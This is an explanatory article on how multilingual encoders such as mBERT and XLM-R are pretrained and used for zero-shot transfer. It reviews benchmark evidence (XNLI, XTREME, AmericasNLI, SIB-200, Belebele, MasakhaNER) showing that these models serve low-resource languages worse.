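# Why multilingual language models serve low-resource languages worse, and why it matters for fair access

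## What multilingual encoders are and how zero-shot transfer works

A multilingual encoder is a language model that converts text in any of roughly a hundred languages into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent the words and sentences. Other software uses the vectors to sort documents, tag words or match a search query to a page. The two best known are mBERT, which Google released in 2018, and XLM-R, which Facebook released in 2019.

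Multilingual encoders appeal to developers because they save the expense of labelling data in every language. To teach a model a task such as sorting news by topic, developers need thousands of examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and few languages besides English have them. With a multilingual encoder, developers can train on the English examples and run the result on Swahili or Urdu, hoping that the skill carries over. It carries over fairly well to French and German, but much less well to languages with little digital text. Speakers of those languages therefore get worse software, even from models that officially cover their language.

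### Pretraining on hidden words

The training method comes from BERT, an English model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) randomly hid 15% of the words and word fragments in ordinary text and trained a network to predict them from the words on both sides. The original text contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. This stage of training on unlabelled text is called pretraining.

The network works in layers, twelve of them in the smaller BERT. At each layer it replaces every word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors in the rest of the sentence, so that "bank" ends up with a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". To fill a blank, it compares the final vector at that position, u, with a stored vector w for every entry in its vocabulary. Doddapaneni, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *A Primer on Pretrained Multilingual Language Models*, give the formula, which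 in simplified notation is:

p(v) = exp(w_v · u) / Σ_j exp(w_j · u)

This gives a probability for each entry v, with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the entry that actually appeared in the text. The penalty is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is 1%. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty.

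Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, shows the result on an English sentence in its mBERT model card, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. With one word hidden in "Hello I'm a … model", mBERT's top guess is "model", at 10%, followed by "world" and "data", at about 5% each. A person would more likely say "fashion". Developers mainly want the vectors that the network builds to make these guesses, rather than the guesses themselves.

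### Splitting text into pieces

A multilingual encoder cannot store a vector for every word of every language, so it uses a subword vocabulary, a fixed list of word pieces. Before pretraining, a program builds this list from strings that recur in the text. If the list contains "play" and "ing" but not "playing", the model receives "playing" as two pieces. Rarer words are split into more pieces.

BERT's English vocabulary has 30,000 word pieces. mBERT's has 110,000 for 104 languages, an average of about 1,060 per language if none were shared. Languages share many pieces, such as names, numerals and related words, but those with more training text get more pieces, and a few languages have most of the text. The Swahili word "anapiga" ("he or she is playing") combines subject, tense and verb. A vocabulary with few Swahili pieces may split it into parts that match none of the three, and a language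 whose script the vocabulary barely covers is worse off still.

### What went into mBERT and XLM-R

Google's engineers built mBERT by training a BERT model on the 104 largest Wikipedias, which differ enormously in size. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, put the compressed English edition at 15.5 gigabytes and the Yoruba one at 10 megabytes. To keep English from dominating the training data, the engineers sampled small Wikipedias more often than their size warranted. They raised each language's share of the text to a power α between 0 and 1, in this case 0.7, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. This made English appear about 100 times as often as Icelandic, instead of about 1,000 times.

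In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, instead of Wikipedia. They used one snapshot for English and twelve for every other language. The corpus spans 100 languages, a few of them romanised versions of others, such as Hindi in Latin letters. English still has 55.6 billion tokens (a token is one word piece or punctuation mark) and Swahili 275 million, a ratio of about 200 to 1. Setting α to 0.3 reduces the ratio in training to about 5 to 1, but this up-sampling only repeats the same Swahili pages more often and adds no new text.

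XLM-R is also bigger than mBERT. Its vocabulary has 250,000 entries, and its large version has 550 million weights, compared with mBERT's 172 million. The size matters because adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its scores, an effect Conneau and colleagues named the curse of multilinguality.

Neither mBERT nor XLM-R can write text, and public attention has long since moved to the models behind chatbots, which can. *MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor covering 1,833 languages, reports that encoders remain the main choice for classification and search when speed matters. It describes XLM-R as "still ubiquitous" and mBERT as largely superseded. mBERT still has users, though. In June 2026 its entry in *reference models*, a list kept by the Hugging Face user ali-vakil, showed 3.39 million downloads. Automated systems also download models,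 so this figure is a better measure of traffic than of the number of users.

### Zero-shot transfer, step by step

Pretraining produces a model that can fill in blanks. To adapt it to a specific task, developers add an output layer and continue training on labelled data, a step called fine-tuning. In zero-shot transfer, they fine-tune the model on labelled data from only one language and test it in another.

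Entailment, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A man is playing a guitar", the sentence "A man is playing an instrument" follows, "Nobody is playing anything" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" does neither. The standard test is XNLI. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From Zero to Hero* that professional translators made it by translating the development and test portions of an English dataset into 14 other languages, including Swahili.

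1. Developers start from a pretrained encoder whose unlabelled text included Swahili.
2. They add an output layer with three outputs, one per label. In a model with vectors of 768 numbers this takes 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, next to nothing beside the 172 million already in mBERT.
3. They feed in some 392,000 labelled English pairs. Each pair goes in as a single sequence, with a special marker in front and another between the two sentences. The output layer takes the final vector of the front marker and turns it into three probabilities. Errors adjust the new weights and all the old ones.
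4. They stop training and feed in Swahili pairs, such as "Mwanamume anapiga gitaa" followed by "Mwanamume anapiga ala ya muziki" (the guitar and the instrument again). Nothing in the model changes.
5. They count how often the likeliest label is the right one.

Step 4 works only if pretraining has placed the Swahili pair close to its English counterpart in vector space, so that an output layer fitted to English can also classify Swahili. Pretraining never showed the model that the Swahili and English texts mean the same thing, so researchers were surprised that masked-word training on separate texts aligned the languages at all.

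In Conneau and colleagues' results, mBERT scored 82.1% on English and 50.4% on Swahili, while the large XLM-R scored 89.1% and 73.9%. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%. mBERT's margin over guessing was roughly a third as large in Swahili as in English, and XLM-R's was nearly three quarters as large.

"Zero-shot" is a slightly loose description of these results, because researchers used labelled data in the test languages to choose among the versions of each model that training produced. For mBERT they used development pairs in each test language, and for XLM-R a pooled set from all fifteen. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully zero-shot. It probably matters little, since choosing a version for each language instead of one for all languages raised an earlier model's average by 0.6 points.

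Zero-shot transfer is easy to confuse with few-shot transfer and zero-shot prompting. Few-shot transfer adds a handful of labelled examples in the target language after the English training. Zero-shot prompting means asking a large language model to do a task without fine-tuning it or showing it any examples.

### The tasks and their scores

Six tasks recur in the evidence.

| Task | What the model does | Usual score |
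|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Marks each word as noun, verb and so on | Accuracy: share of words tagged correctly |
| Dependency parsing | Links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and names the relation | UAS: share of words with the right head; LAS: share with the right head and relation |
| Named entity recognition | Finds the names of people, places and organisations | F1 |
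| Entailment | Decides whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Accuracy |
| Question answering | Marks the words in a passage that answer a question | Exact match, or F1 over the words of the answer |
| Topic classification | Assigns a text to a subject | Accuracy or F1 |

F1 combines precision P, the share of the items the model marked that are correct, with recall R, the share of the true items that it found: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a text has four names and the model marks five, three of them correctly. Then P is 0.60, R is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. In parsing, a parser that attaches all five words of "The dog chased the cat" to the right heads but labels "cat" as the subject has a UAS of 100 and a LAS of 80.

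Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the task has the same name. Wu and Dredze score named entity recognition by F1 over whole names. Lauscher and colleagues report accuracy, which is higher when it counts every word, because most words are not names and a model is marked correct for not labeling them. Lauscher and colleagues also prefer UAS to LAS because annotators label relations differently across languages. Language coverage varies even more than scoring does. XNLI covers 15 languages, while the topic dataset *Taxi1500* (2023) covers 1,500.

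### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text and few or no labelled datasets, however many people speak it. The most widely used classification, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts languages into six classes. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of entries in two large catalogues, LDC and ELRA.

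| Class | Text and labelled data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
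| 4 | Text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 to 2 include 98% of the languages, with about 2.3 billion speakers. Most of these languages are also unseen, meaning that mBERT and XLM-R were pretrained on none of their text. Even a seen language may have had little text in pretraining. Oromo counts as seen by XLM-R with only 8 million tokens, about one for every 7,000 in English.

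Joshi and colleagues use Dutch and Somali to show how loosely a language's resources follow its number of speakers. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali only 5,500. The two catalogues listed 69 datasets for Dutch and 2 for Somali. Languages in the same class can also have very different numbers of speakers. Class 1, for example, contains both Breton, with 210,000 speakers, and Kabyle, with 5.6 million.

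The classes are still only a rough measure. A dataset counts as one item whether it holds a thousand sentences or a million, and the size of a language's Wikipedia is an unreliable guide to how much text the language has. Wu and Dredze's grouping by archive size puts the Cebuano edition level with the Japanese and Italian ones, largely because a bot wrote most of its articles. The counts also date from 2020. The amount of training text for a language varies by model, so a language can have very little in mBERT, which was trained only on Wikipedia, and a reasonable amount in XLM-R.

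### Three different gaps

Researchers who write that a multilingual model does badly on a language may be comparing its score with any of three other scores, and these comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

The transfer gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same task in the source language, most often English, and in the target language. For Swahili entailment, the gap is 31.7 points with mBERT and 15.2 with XLM-R. The transfer gap is the natural measure of unequal service, but it also shrinks when the English score falls, so a model equally bad in every language would have no gap.

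Someone deciding whether to use a multilingual model in Yoruba, for example, needs to know how it compares with the alternatives in Yoruba. Wu and Dredze trained mBERT on labelled data in each language and compared it with older systems trained for the same language. On named entity recognition in the languages with the smallest Wikipedias, mBERT scored more than 10 points lower. This is a more serious failure than any transfer gap, because it means the newer technology was the wrong choice for that task in those languages. Researchers often call the older systems non-pretrained baselines, but the term is a little loose, because the one for tagging and parsing used ELMo, an earlier pretrained model.

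A third comparison is with the same encoder's score after adaptation, either on labelled examples or through language adaptation, which is continued pretraining on unlabelled text in the new language. When Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on the entailment training set machine-translated into all the test languages, its Swahili score rose from 73.9% to 78.0%, while English stayed at 89.1%. This closed about a quarter of the transfer gap without new human labelling, but it required an existing machine translation system for Swahili. In dependency parsing, Lauscher and colleagues gained up to 40 points of UAS for some languages from as few as ten labelled sentences. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean that the encoder contains little information about the language, or that it contains a good deal that fine-tuning on English alone did not bring out.

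## Zero-shot test scores across tasks and languages

In zero-shot tests from English, the number of points an encoder loses varies by language and also varies greatly by task. Most of these tests date from 2020 to 2023, so the scores mainly describe encoders from those years.

### Five tasks, mostly in well-resourced languages

Lauscher and colleagues tested the smaller "base" versions of mBERT and XLM-R on five tasks in 21 languages besides English, though no single task covered all 21. For parsing, tagging and named entity recognition, they froze the encoder and trained only the layers on top of it, because this gave slightly better scores. For entailment and question answering, they fine-tuned the whole model.

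Every score was lower than in English. mBERT's named entity recognition score dropped by only 2.6 points in Italian but by 31.7 in Arabic. XLM-R's entailment score dropped by 6.1 points in French and 20.2 in Swahili. The table gives XLM-R's English scores and its drops from them, with mBERT's average drops for comparison.

| Task | English score | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Average drop | mBERT's average drop |
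|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing (UAS) | 92.0 | 16.3 (Swedish) | 85.4 (Chinese) | 46.6 | 40.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.3 | 10.7 (Swedish) | 77.0 (Japanese) | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 72.5 | 14.5 (Spanish) | 26.2 (Chinese) | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 91.6 | 0.9 (Finnish) | 34.8 (Chinese) | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Entailment | 84.3 | 5.8 (Spanish) | 20.2 (Swahili) | 10.9 | 16.9 |

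The averages for parsing, tagging and named entity recognition leave out Hindi and Hebrew because the published drops for those two languages are identical on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

The largest losses have little to do with scarce text. XLM-R's parsing score in Chinese fell to 6.6, meaning it attached about one word in fifteen to the right head. Yet Chinese is among the best-documented languages on the web, and the same model lost only 11.0 points on Chinese entailment. The way the model splits text is a likely cause. Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, and a parser must give an answer for every word, so badly placed splits hurt it more than they hurt a model that gives one answer per sentence pair. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) also found in *XTREME* that XLM-R was weaker in Chinese and Japanese, and they suspected both the splitting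 and a shortage of Chinese characters in the vocabulary.

Most of the 21 languages are well resourced, and XLM-R's pretraining text included all of them. Swahili is the only clearly low-resource language, and it had the largest drop on entailment with both models. Lauscher and colleagues relate the drops to both distance from English and the amount of pretraining text, but their study is better evidence about distance because it includes so few low-resource languages.

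### Grammar and meaning

Parsing and tagging lost far more than entailment did, and Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider set of tests. Their benchmark, XTREME, combines nine existing tasks in 40 languages from 12 families and uses only English labels for training. The table shows seven of the tasks and leaves out two that match sentences to their translations and need no fine-tuning. The middle columns give the transfer gap, averaged over the other languages, for mBERT and the large XLM-R in 2020. The last two columns give average scores, not gaps, that Marone and colleagues published in 2025 for the base XLM-R and their own mmBERT.

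| Task | Test data | mBERT gap | XLM-R large gap | XLM-R base score | mmBERT base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (XNLI) | Translated from English | 16.5 | 10.2 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Paraphrase detection (PAWS-X) | Translated from English | 14.1 | 12.4 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | Translated from English | 25.0 | 16.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | Partly translated | 27.5 | 19.1 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
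| Question answering (TyDiQA) | Written in each language | 22.2 | 13.3 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Named entity recognition (WikiANN) | Labelled automatically in each language | 23.6 | 19.8 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Annotated in each language | 25.5 | 24.3 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

Moving from mBERT to the large XLM-R cut the average gap on the first five tasks, which depend on meaning, from 21.1 points to 14.3, but it cut the gap on tagging by barely a point. More text and a bigger model evidently helped much more with meaning than with grammar.

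Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the order of part-of-speech tags. A tagger fine-tuned on English learns to expect English sequences, such as determiner, adjective, noun, but languages with a different word order produce others. In other languages, mBERT correctly tagged 50.6% of the three-tag sequences that had also occurred in the English training data, but only 12.1% of those that had not. Its accuracy also fell on new sequences in English, but only to 63.0%.

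Each sentence pair in an entailment task has one label, so a model can misread much of a sentence's structure and still pick the right answer. Even so, mBERT did not always give the same answer in other languages as it did in English. Of the pairs it classified correctly in English, it got 71.8% right in other languages, and on the pairs it missed in English, its answers in other languages were about random.

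The 2025 scores suggest that the difference between grammar tasks and meaning tasks has persisted. mmBERT beat the base XLM-R by about 2 to 4 points on the meaning tasks, but it gained nothing on tagging and lost 3.2 points on named entity recognition. Marone and colleagues think a newer method of splitting text that accounts for the spaces before words would probably help with tagging and entity recognition. These scores are averages across languages, so they do not show whether the gap with English has narrowed. They are also not directly comparable with the 2020 results for the larger XLM-R.

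Score gaps are also not directly comparable across tasks. Guessing gets a third of entailment questions right, so a model that scores 84 in English can lose only about 51 points before it is guessing, whereas a parser's score can fall almost to zero. A small entailment gap may therefore be more serious than it looks.

XTREME cannot show how low scores fall for languages with very little text. Hu and colleagues chose all 40 of its languages from the 100 with the largest Wikipedias, partly so that existing models would cover them. The 40 include some low-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Javanese, but none of the thousands that no encoder has been trained on.

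### Languages that the encoder has barely seen or never seen

*AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) tests entailment in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which were in XLM-R's pretraining text. The languages are Aymara, Asháninka, Bribri, Guaraní, Nahuatl, Otomí, Quechua, Rarámuri, Shipibo-Konibo and Wixarika. Translators worked from the Spanish version of XNLI because it is easier to find people who know one of these languages and Spanish than one of them and English. Each test set has about 750 sentence pairs.

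The base XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, averaged 38.5%, about 5 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The same model averaged 74.2% on the 15 XNLI languages, about 41 points above guessing. The scores behind the 38.5% average ranged from 36.1% in Aymara to 42.6% in Nahuatl. With 750 pairs, random guessing would score above 36.7% about one time in forty, so the results for Aymara and Rarámuri (36.4%) are hard to distinguish from chance.

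Some of these languages have millions of speakers, including Aymara with over two million and the Quechua family with 8 to 10 million. Entailment had the smallest gap among well-resourced languages but barely works here, so that small gap is a poor guide to performance on unseen languages. The problem seems to have been the model's lack of training in these languages rather than an inability to handle entailment. When Ebrahimi and colleagues first continued its pretraining on Quechua text, the Quechua score rose from 37.2% to 61.8%, although the average over the ten languages reached only 43.7%.

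*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests an easier task in far more languages. Four annotators sorted English sentences into seven topics, such as sports, health and politics. Professional translators had already translated these sentences into about 200 other languages for the FLORES-200 benchmark, so each label could be copied to all the translations. The dataset covers 205 languages and dialects, 128 of them in Joshi and colleagues' classes 0 to 2, and has 701 training sentences and 204 test sentences in each. A model that always answered "science/technology", the most common topic, would score 25%.

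The large XLM-R, fine-tuned on the English sentences, scored 92.1% on English and less than 70% in 81 of the 205 languages. It averaged 82.4% on the 79 Indo-European languages, 41.4% on the 34 Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa and 34.8% on the five Nilotic ones. Kinship with English does not explain these differences, since Basque and Japanese, neither known to be related to English, scored 89.2% and 89.3%.

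Pretraining coverage explains more of the difference in scores. XLM-R saw 90 of the 205 languages in pretraining. In those languages, fine-tuning on English labels for this simple task worked about as well as fine-tuning on labels in the test language. In unseen languages written in a familiar script, English labels worked much worse than labels in the test language.

Reading comprehension is harder. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests it with 900 four-choice questions on 488 short passages from FLORES-200. Translators put the questions into 122 language variants, including seven languages in two scripts each. Guessing scores 25%, and a simple model that looked only at which words occurred scored 28%, so surface clues help little. Four authors each answered about 30 of the English questions and averaged 97.6%.

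The large XLM-R, fine-tuned on English multiple-choice questions, scored 76.2% in English and averaged 53.8% in other languages. It scored at least 50% in 79 of the 122 language variants and at least 70% in only 19. The average includes languages the model saw in pretraining, so it probably overstates performance on unseen ones.

The results for named entity recognition are less clear. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) presents news text in 20 languages of sub-Saharan Africa, in which native speakers marked dates and the names of people, places and organisations. The task has no useful chance level, because a model that marks nothing gets an F1 of 0. XLM-R's published scores on the dataset, 84.1 for the base version and 85.1 for the large one, come from fine-tuning on labels in each language, so they are not zero-shot scores. For the zero-shot test, the researchers used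 mDeBERTaV3, an encoder about the size of the base XLM-R that also covers 100 languages, and left out the dates.

mDeBERTaV3 averaged 56.9 across 20 languages when fine-tuned on English, and 87.3 when fine-tuned on each language's own labels. Its pretraining text included only three of these languages: Hausa, Swahili and Xhosa. With English fine-tuning, those three averaged 61.6, slightly above the 56.1 average for the other 17. Individual scores varied widely. Swahili scored 87.9, but Xhosa scored 24.5, the lowest of all 20. Chichewa, which was not in the pretraining text, scored 80.1.

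Capitalisation may explain Xhosa's low score. Xhosa, Zulu and Shona put the capital letter of a name after a prefix, as in "isiXhosa". A model that has learnt from English to look for a capital at the start of a word will miss many of these names, and Adelani and colleagues suggest that this limits transfer. Scores for Zulu and Shona were also low, at 44.7 and 37.1.

| Benchmark | Task | Languages in the encoder's pretraining | Zero-shot score from English | Score for comparison | Guessing |
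|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmericasNLI | Entailment | 0 of 10 | 38.5 | 74.2 (15 XNLI languages) | 33.3 |
| MasakhaNER 2.0 | Named entity recognition | 3 of 20 | 56.9 | 87.3 (with labels in each language) | None |
| SIB-200 | Topic classification | 90 of 205 | 41.4 (Atlantic-Congo languages) | 92.1 (English) | 25 |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | Some of 122 | 53.8 | 76.2 (English) | 25 |

### Whether English is the right source

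Xhosa's score of 24.5 is low largely because the encoder was fine-tuned on English. When Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on Zulu, it scored 83.7 on Xhosa. They tried 42 source languages for each of the 20 African target languages, and the best source for each averaged 71.3, 14 points above English. The best source was usually another African language, often a neighbour. News in neighbouring countries mentions many of the same politicians and towns, which helps a model recognize names. For Swahili, however, the best source was German, which beat English by less than a point.

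However, achieving the 14-point gain requires knowing which of the 42 sources is best, and finding that out takes labelled test data in the target language, which a developer in this position lacks. Adelani and colleagues also trained a ranking program to predict the best source from features such as geographic distance and shared names. Its first choice averaged 64.2, achieving about half of the possible gain.

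Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, asked a different question: if a developer can afford labels in one language only, and does not yet know which languages the system will have to serve, which should it be? They measured how well a source S serves a target T as

Z(S→T) = E(M^S, T) / E(M^T, T)

Here E(M^S, T) is the score on T of a model fine-tuned on S, and E(M^T, T) is the score of the same model fine-tuned on T. A value of 0.9 means that fine-tuning on the source language gives 90% of the score that fine-tuning on the target language would give. Dividing by E(M^T, T) removes some of the difference in difficulty between test languages, which remains in the ordinary transfer gap.

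In tests of mBERT and mT5, a multilingual model that can also write text, on entailment, paraphrase detection and question answering, at least one other language was a better training source than English in five of the six combinations of model and task. On entailment with mBERT, training on German recovered 2.0 percentage points more than training on English on average. With mT5, training on Bulgarian recovered 3.0 points more. This is surprising because the German and Bulgarian training data were machine translations of the English data. Translation quality still affects the comparison, since a language with good translation software will look like a better source than one without.

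The average gains are also a poor guide to results for low-resource languages. On Swahili entailment, English was a better source language than all 13 others (excluding Swahili itself) with mBERT, but worse than 12 of them with mT5. Whether a developer serving Swahili speakers should use English as the source therefore depends on the model. A closely related language is a safer choice. Hindi beat English as a source for Urdu with both models, by 7.5 percentage points with mBERT and 5.7 with mT5.

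In SIB-200, the choice of fine-tuning language hardly mattered. Fine-tuning XLM-R on English, French, Chinese or Arabic gave average scores between 69.1% and 69.5% across language families, and between 41.4% and 42.0% on the Atlantic-Congo languages. Switching from one large language to another does not help an unseen language that resembles neither. Scores improve with labelled data in a related language, but for most low-resource languages no such data exists. Hu and colleagues used English as the source language, although they knew it was often not the best one, because many tasks have training data only in English.

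### How far to trust the scores

Translated test sets make it possible to compare languages. If every language has the same questions, a lower score in Tigrinya than in Portuguese cannot come from harder questions. But translation produces text that nobody would have written in Tigrinya. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that such "translationese" may make the task differ between languages, and that their passages, taken from English news, children's and travel articles, do not capture what is specific to other cultures.

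It is unclear which way translated tests bias the results. Hu and colleagues think such tests may understate a model's ability, since translations use a narrower range of words than original writing. But the tests' English topics and phrasing could just as well help a model that learnt its task in English. When Hu and colleagues replaced human translations with machine translations, mBERT scored 2.4 points higher on entailment and 3.0 points lower on question answering, so the direction seems to depend on the task.

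Translation errors are a separate problem. Annotators working on Belebele found mistakes in FLORES-200, especially in lower-resource languages. SIB-200 also uses the FLORES-200 translations, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent, and a poor translation could lower a language's score on both.

Tests with separate data for each language avoid translation, but their scores are not directly comparable across languages. Hu and colleagues give this caution about their tagging and name-finding tasks. Some of their tagging test sets have 47 sentences and others more than 20,000. They also suspect that scores in Finnish and Indonesian were high on one question-answering test because the Wikipedia passages in those languages are simpler.

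The labels are imperfect. The four SIB-200 annotators agreed only moderately on the topics, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.44, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Ebrahimi and colleagues had someone relabel 450 of their Bribri pairs without seeing the official labels. The new labels matched the official ones 76.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the English originals and 71.6% for the Spanish, so translation into Bribri did little damage to the labels. Because even a human disagreed with nearly a quarter of the Bribri labels, a realistic ceiling on this test is well below 100%, and the gap between XLM-R and a competent human is smaller than the raw scores imply, though still very large.

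Models can also score points without doing the task. The people who wrote the original English entailment pairs left clues in the second sentences, and translations can preserve them. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on training pairs machine-translated into the ten Indigenous languages, and it averaged 49.1%. It still averaged 44.2% when the first sentence was removed from every pair, leaving nothing to compare. The English-trained model fell to 33.4% in the same test, about the level expected from guessing.

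With 204 test sentences per language, a SIB-200 score of 41% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That margin is far smaller than the differences between language families, but it often matters when comparing two neighbouring languages. The benchmarks do seem to agree on the broad ranking of languages. Across the 15 XNLI languages and three encoders, Bandarkar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between Belebele and XNLI scores after fine-tuning on machine-translated data.

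The test sentences are probably tidier than what people write. Some of the AmericasNLI translators reported that speakers often switch into Spanish for certain topics, and Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that would need little Spanish vocabulary. The languages are also a selective sample, because a benchmark needs translators who can write the language, and a settled spelling helps. Only 21 of SIB-200's 205 languages come from class 0, the largest of Joshi and colleagues' classes and the one with the least text. Those 21 are unlikely to be the worst served in that class, so average scores on these benchmarks probably overstate how well encoders would do on the languages they leave out.

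## Tests that use labelled data in the low-resource language

A low zero-shot score can reflect weak pretraining or only the lack of labels in the target language. To find out which, researchers fine-tune the encoder on labelled data in that language, train an older kind of system on the same labels, and test both on the same sentences. Supervision and the difficulty of the language are the same for both systems, so the difference in score mostly reflects how much the encoder's pretraining helps in that language. If missing labels were the only problem, the encoder would score higher, but in languages with very little text it often scores lower.

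### mBERT against older systems

Wu and Dredze ran this test with mBERT on 99 languages for named entity recognition and on 54 for part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. In each language, they fine-tuned all of mBERT's weights and used development data to choose the settings. For named entity recognition, they compared mBERT with a 2017 tagger by the researchers who built the test data. For tagging and parsing, they compared it with the ELMo-based system that had the highest labelled attachment score (LAS) in a 2018 competition.

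They grouped the languages by the amount of text mBERT had seen, using a measure they call WikiSize:

WikiSize = log₂(size of the language's Wikipedia archive in megabytes)

The English archive is 15.5 gigabytes, or about 15,500 megabytes, and the base-2 logarithm of 15,500 is 13.9, which rounds to 14. The Yoruba archive is 10 megabytes, which gives a logarithm of 3.3, rounded to 3. Each increase of one on this scale means twice as much text.

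mBERT matched or beat the older systems in languages at WikiSize 6 or above (archives of more than about 44 megabytes), except that it was worse at names in the languages with the very largest archives. Below 6, its scores fell much faster than theirs. Of the 99 languages, 29 are below 6, including Swahili, Nepali and Punjabi, which each have many millions of speakers. The fall was steepest on names, where mBERT was more than 10 points behind in the group with the smallest archives.

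A program built the test data for names from Wikipedia, so they contain errors, and they may suit a tagger made by the same team. But mBERT's pretraining text was also Wikipedia, which should have helped it. In Latvian parsing, mBERT attached words to their heads slightly better than the older system (UAS 88.7 against 88.3) but was much worse at naming the relations (LAS 77.8 against 84.5). The older system had learnt tagging and parsing together, while the mBERT parser had no part-of-speech information, and earlier work had found that adding it raises LAS considerably. Some of the LAS deficit therefore comes from the set-up and not from mBERT's vectors.

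### Why mBERT fell behind

Wu and Dredze first looked for the cause with a regression, a straight-line fit that predicts mBERT's F1 on names from properties of each language. They tried the number of labelled training sentences and WikiSize, both on a log₂ scale, so each one-unit increase is a doubling.

| Change | Change in F1, factor fitted alone | Change in F1, both fitted together |
|---|---|---|
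| Twice as many labelled sentences | +3.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Twice as much Wikipedia text | +1.5 points | −1.4 points |

The negative coefficient for Wikipedia text in the last column is more likely to come from the two factors rising together than from extra text making mBERT worse. They rise together because the labelled sentences came from Wikipedia. In a regression of this type, a factor's coefficient on its own equals its coefficient in the joint fit plus the other factor's coefficient multiplied by d, the average amount by which the other factor rises for each unit increase in the first. Here 1.5 = −1.4 + 2.9 × d, so d = 1.0, which means that a language with twice as much Wikipedia text had, on average, twice as many labelled sentences. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of text from the effect of labels, and Wu and Dredze acknowledge that it does not explain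 why mBERT does badly.

In "Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?" (2020), Wu and Dredze tested whether small languages suffer from sharing a model with a hundred others. If they do, a BERT model trained on one small language alone should do better than mBERT. Wu and Dredze trained such models from scratch for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, whose Wikipedias ranged from 28.8 million tokens (Afrikaans) down to 0.9 million (Yoruba). They tried four configurations for each language, including a smaller network and a smaller vocabulary. They also trained models on two pairs of related languages, Latvian with Lithuanian and Afrikaans with Dutch, but did not pair Mongolian or Yoruba because neither had a close relative in mBERT.

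| Named entity recognition (F1) | WikiSize | Older system | mBERT | Best single-language BERT | Two-language BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 7 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Afrikaans | 6 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Mongolian | 5 | 76.4 | 64.7 | 58.9 | – |
| Yoruba | 3 | 94.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | – |

The models trained on a single low-resource language beat mBERT on only one task, Latvian tagging, and by less than a tenth of a point. Training with other languages seems to have helped the low-resource languages. With the same settings, the UAS for Afrikaans parsing rose from 86.9 for the model trained on Afrikaans alone to 88.6 for the one trained on Afrikaans and Dutch. mBERT, trained on 104 languages, reached 89.7. Latvian gained much less from training with Lithuanian, perhaps because the Lithuanian Wikipedia is no bigger than the Latvian one, whereas the Dutch Wikipedia is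 over ten times the size of the Afrikaans one.

Each single-language model was trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped, so mBERT's lead there might have shrunk with more time. The Mongolian and Yoruba models had already begun to memorise their training text, so more time would probably not have helped them. The main limit for languages like these seems to be the shortage of text, though a training method that learns more from each sentence might ease it.

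### Nine African languages

mBERT is an old model, and XLM-R had far more text in most small languages. Buzaaba and others have repeated the comparison with newer encoders. Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, present treebanks, which are collections of sentences with the grammar marked by hand, for nine languages: Efik, Hausa, isiXhosa, Kinyarwanda, Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), Runyankore, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Three native speakers worked on each. The treebanks range from 464 sentences in isiXhosa to 1,491 in Swahili, with 70% for training.

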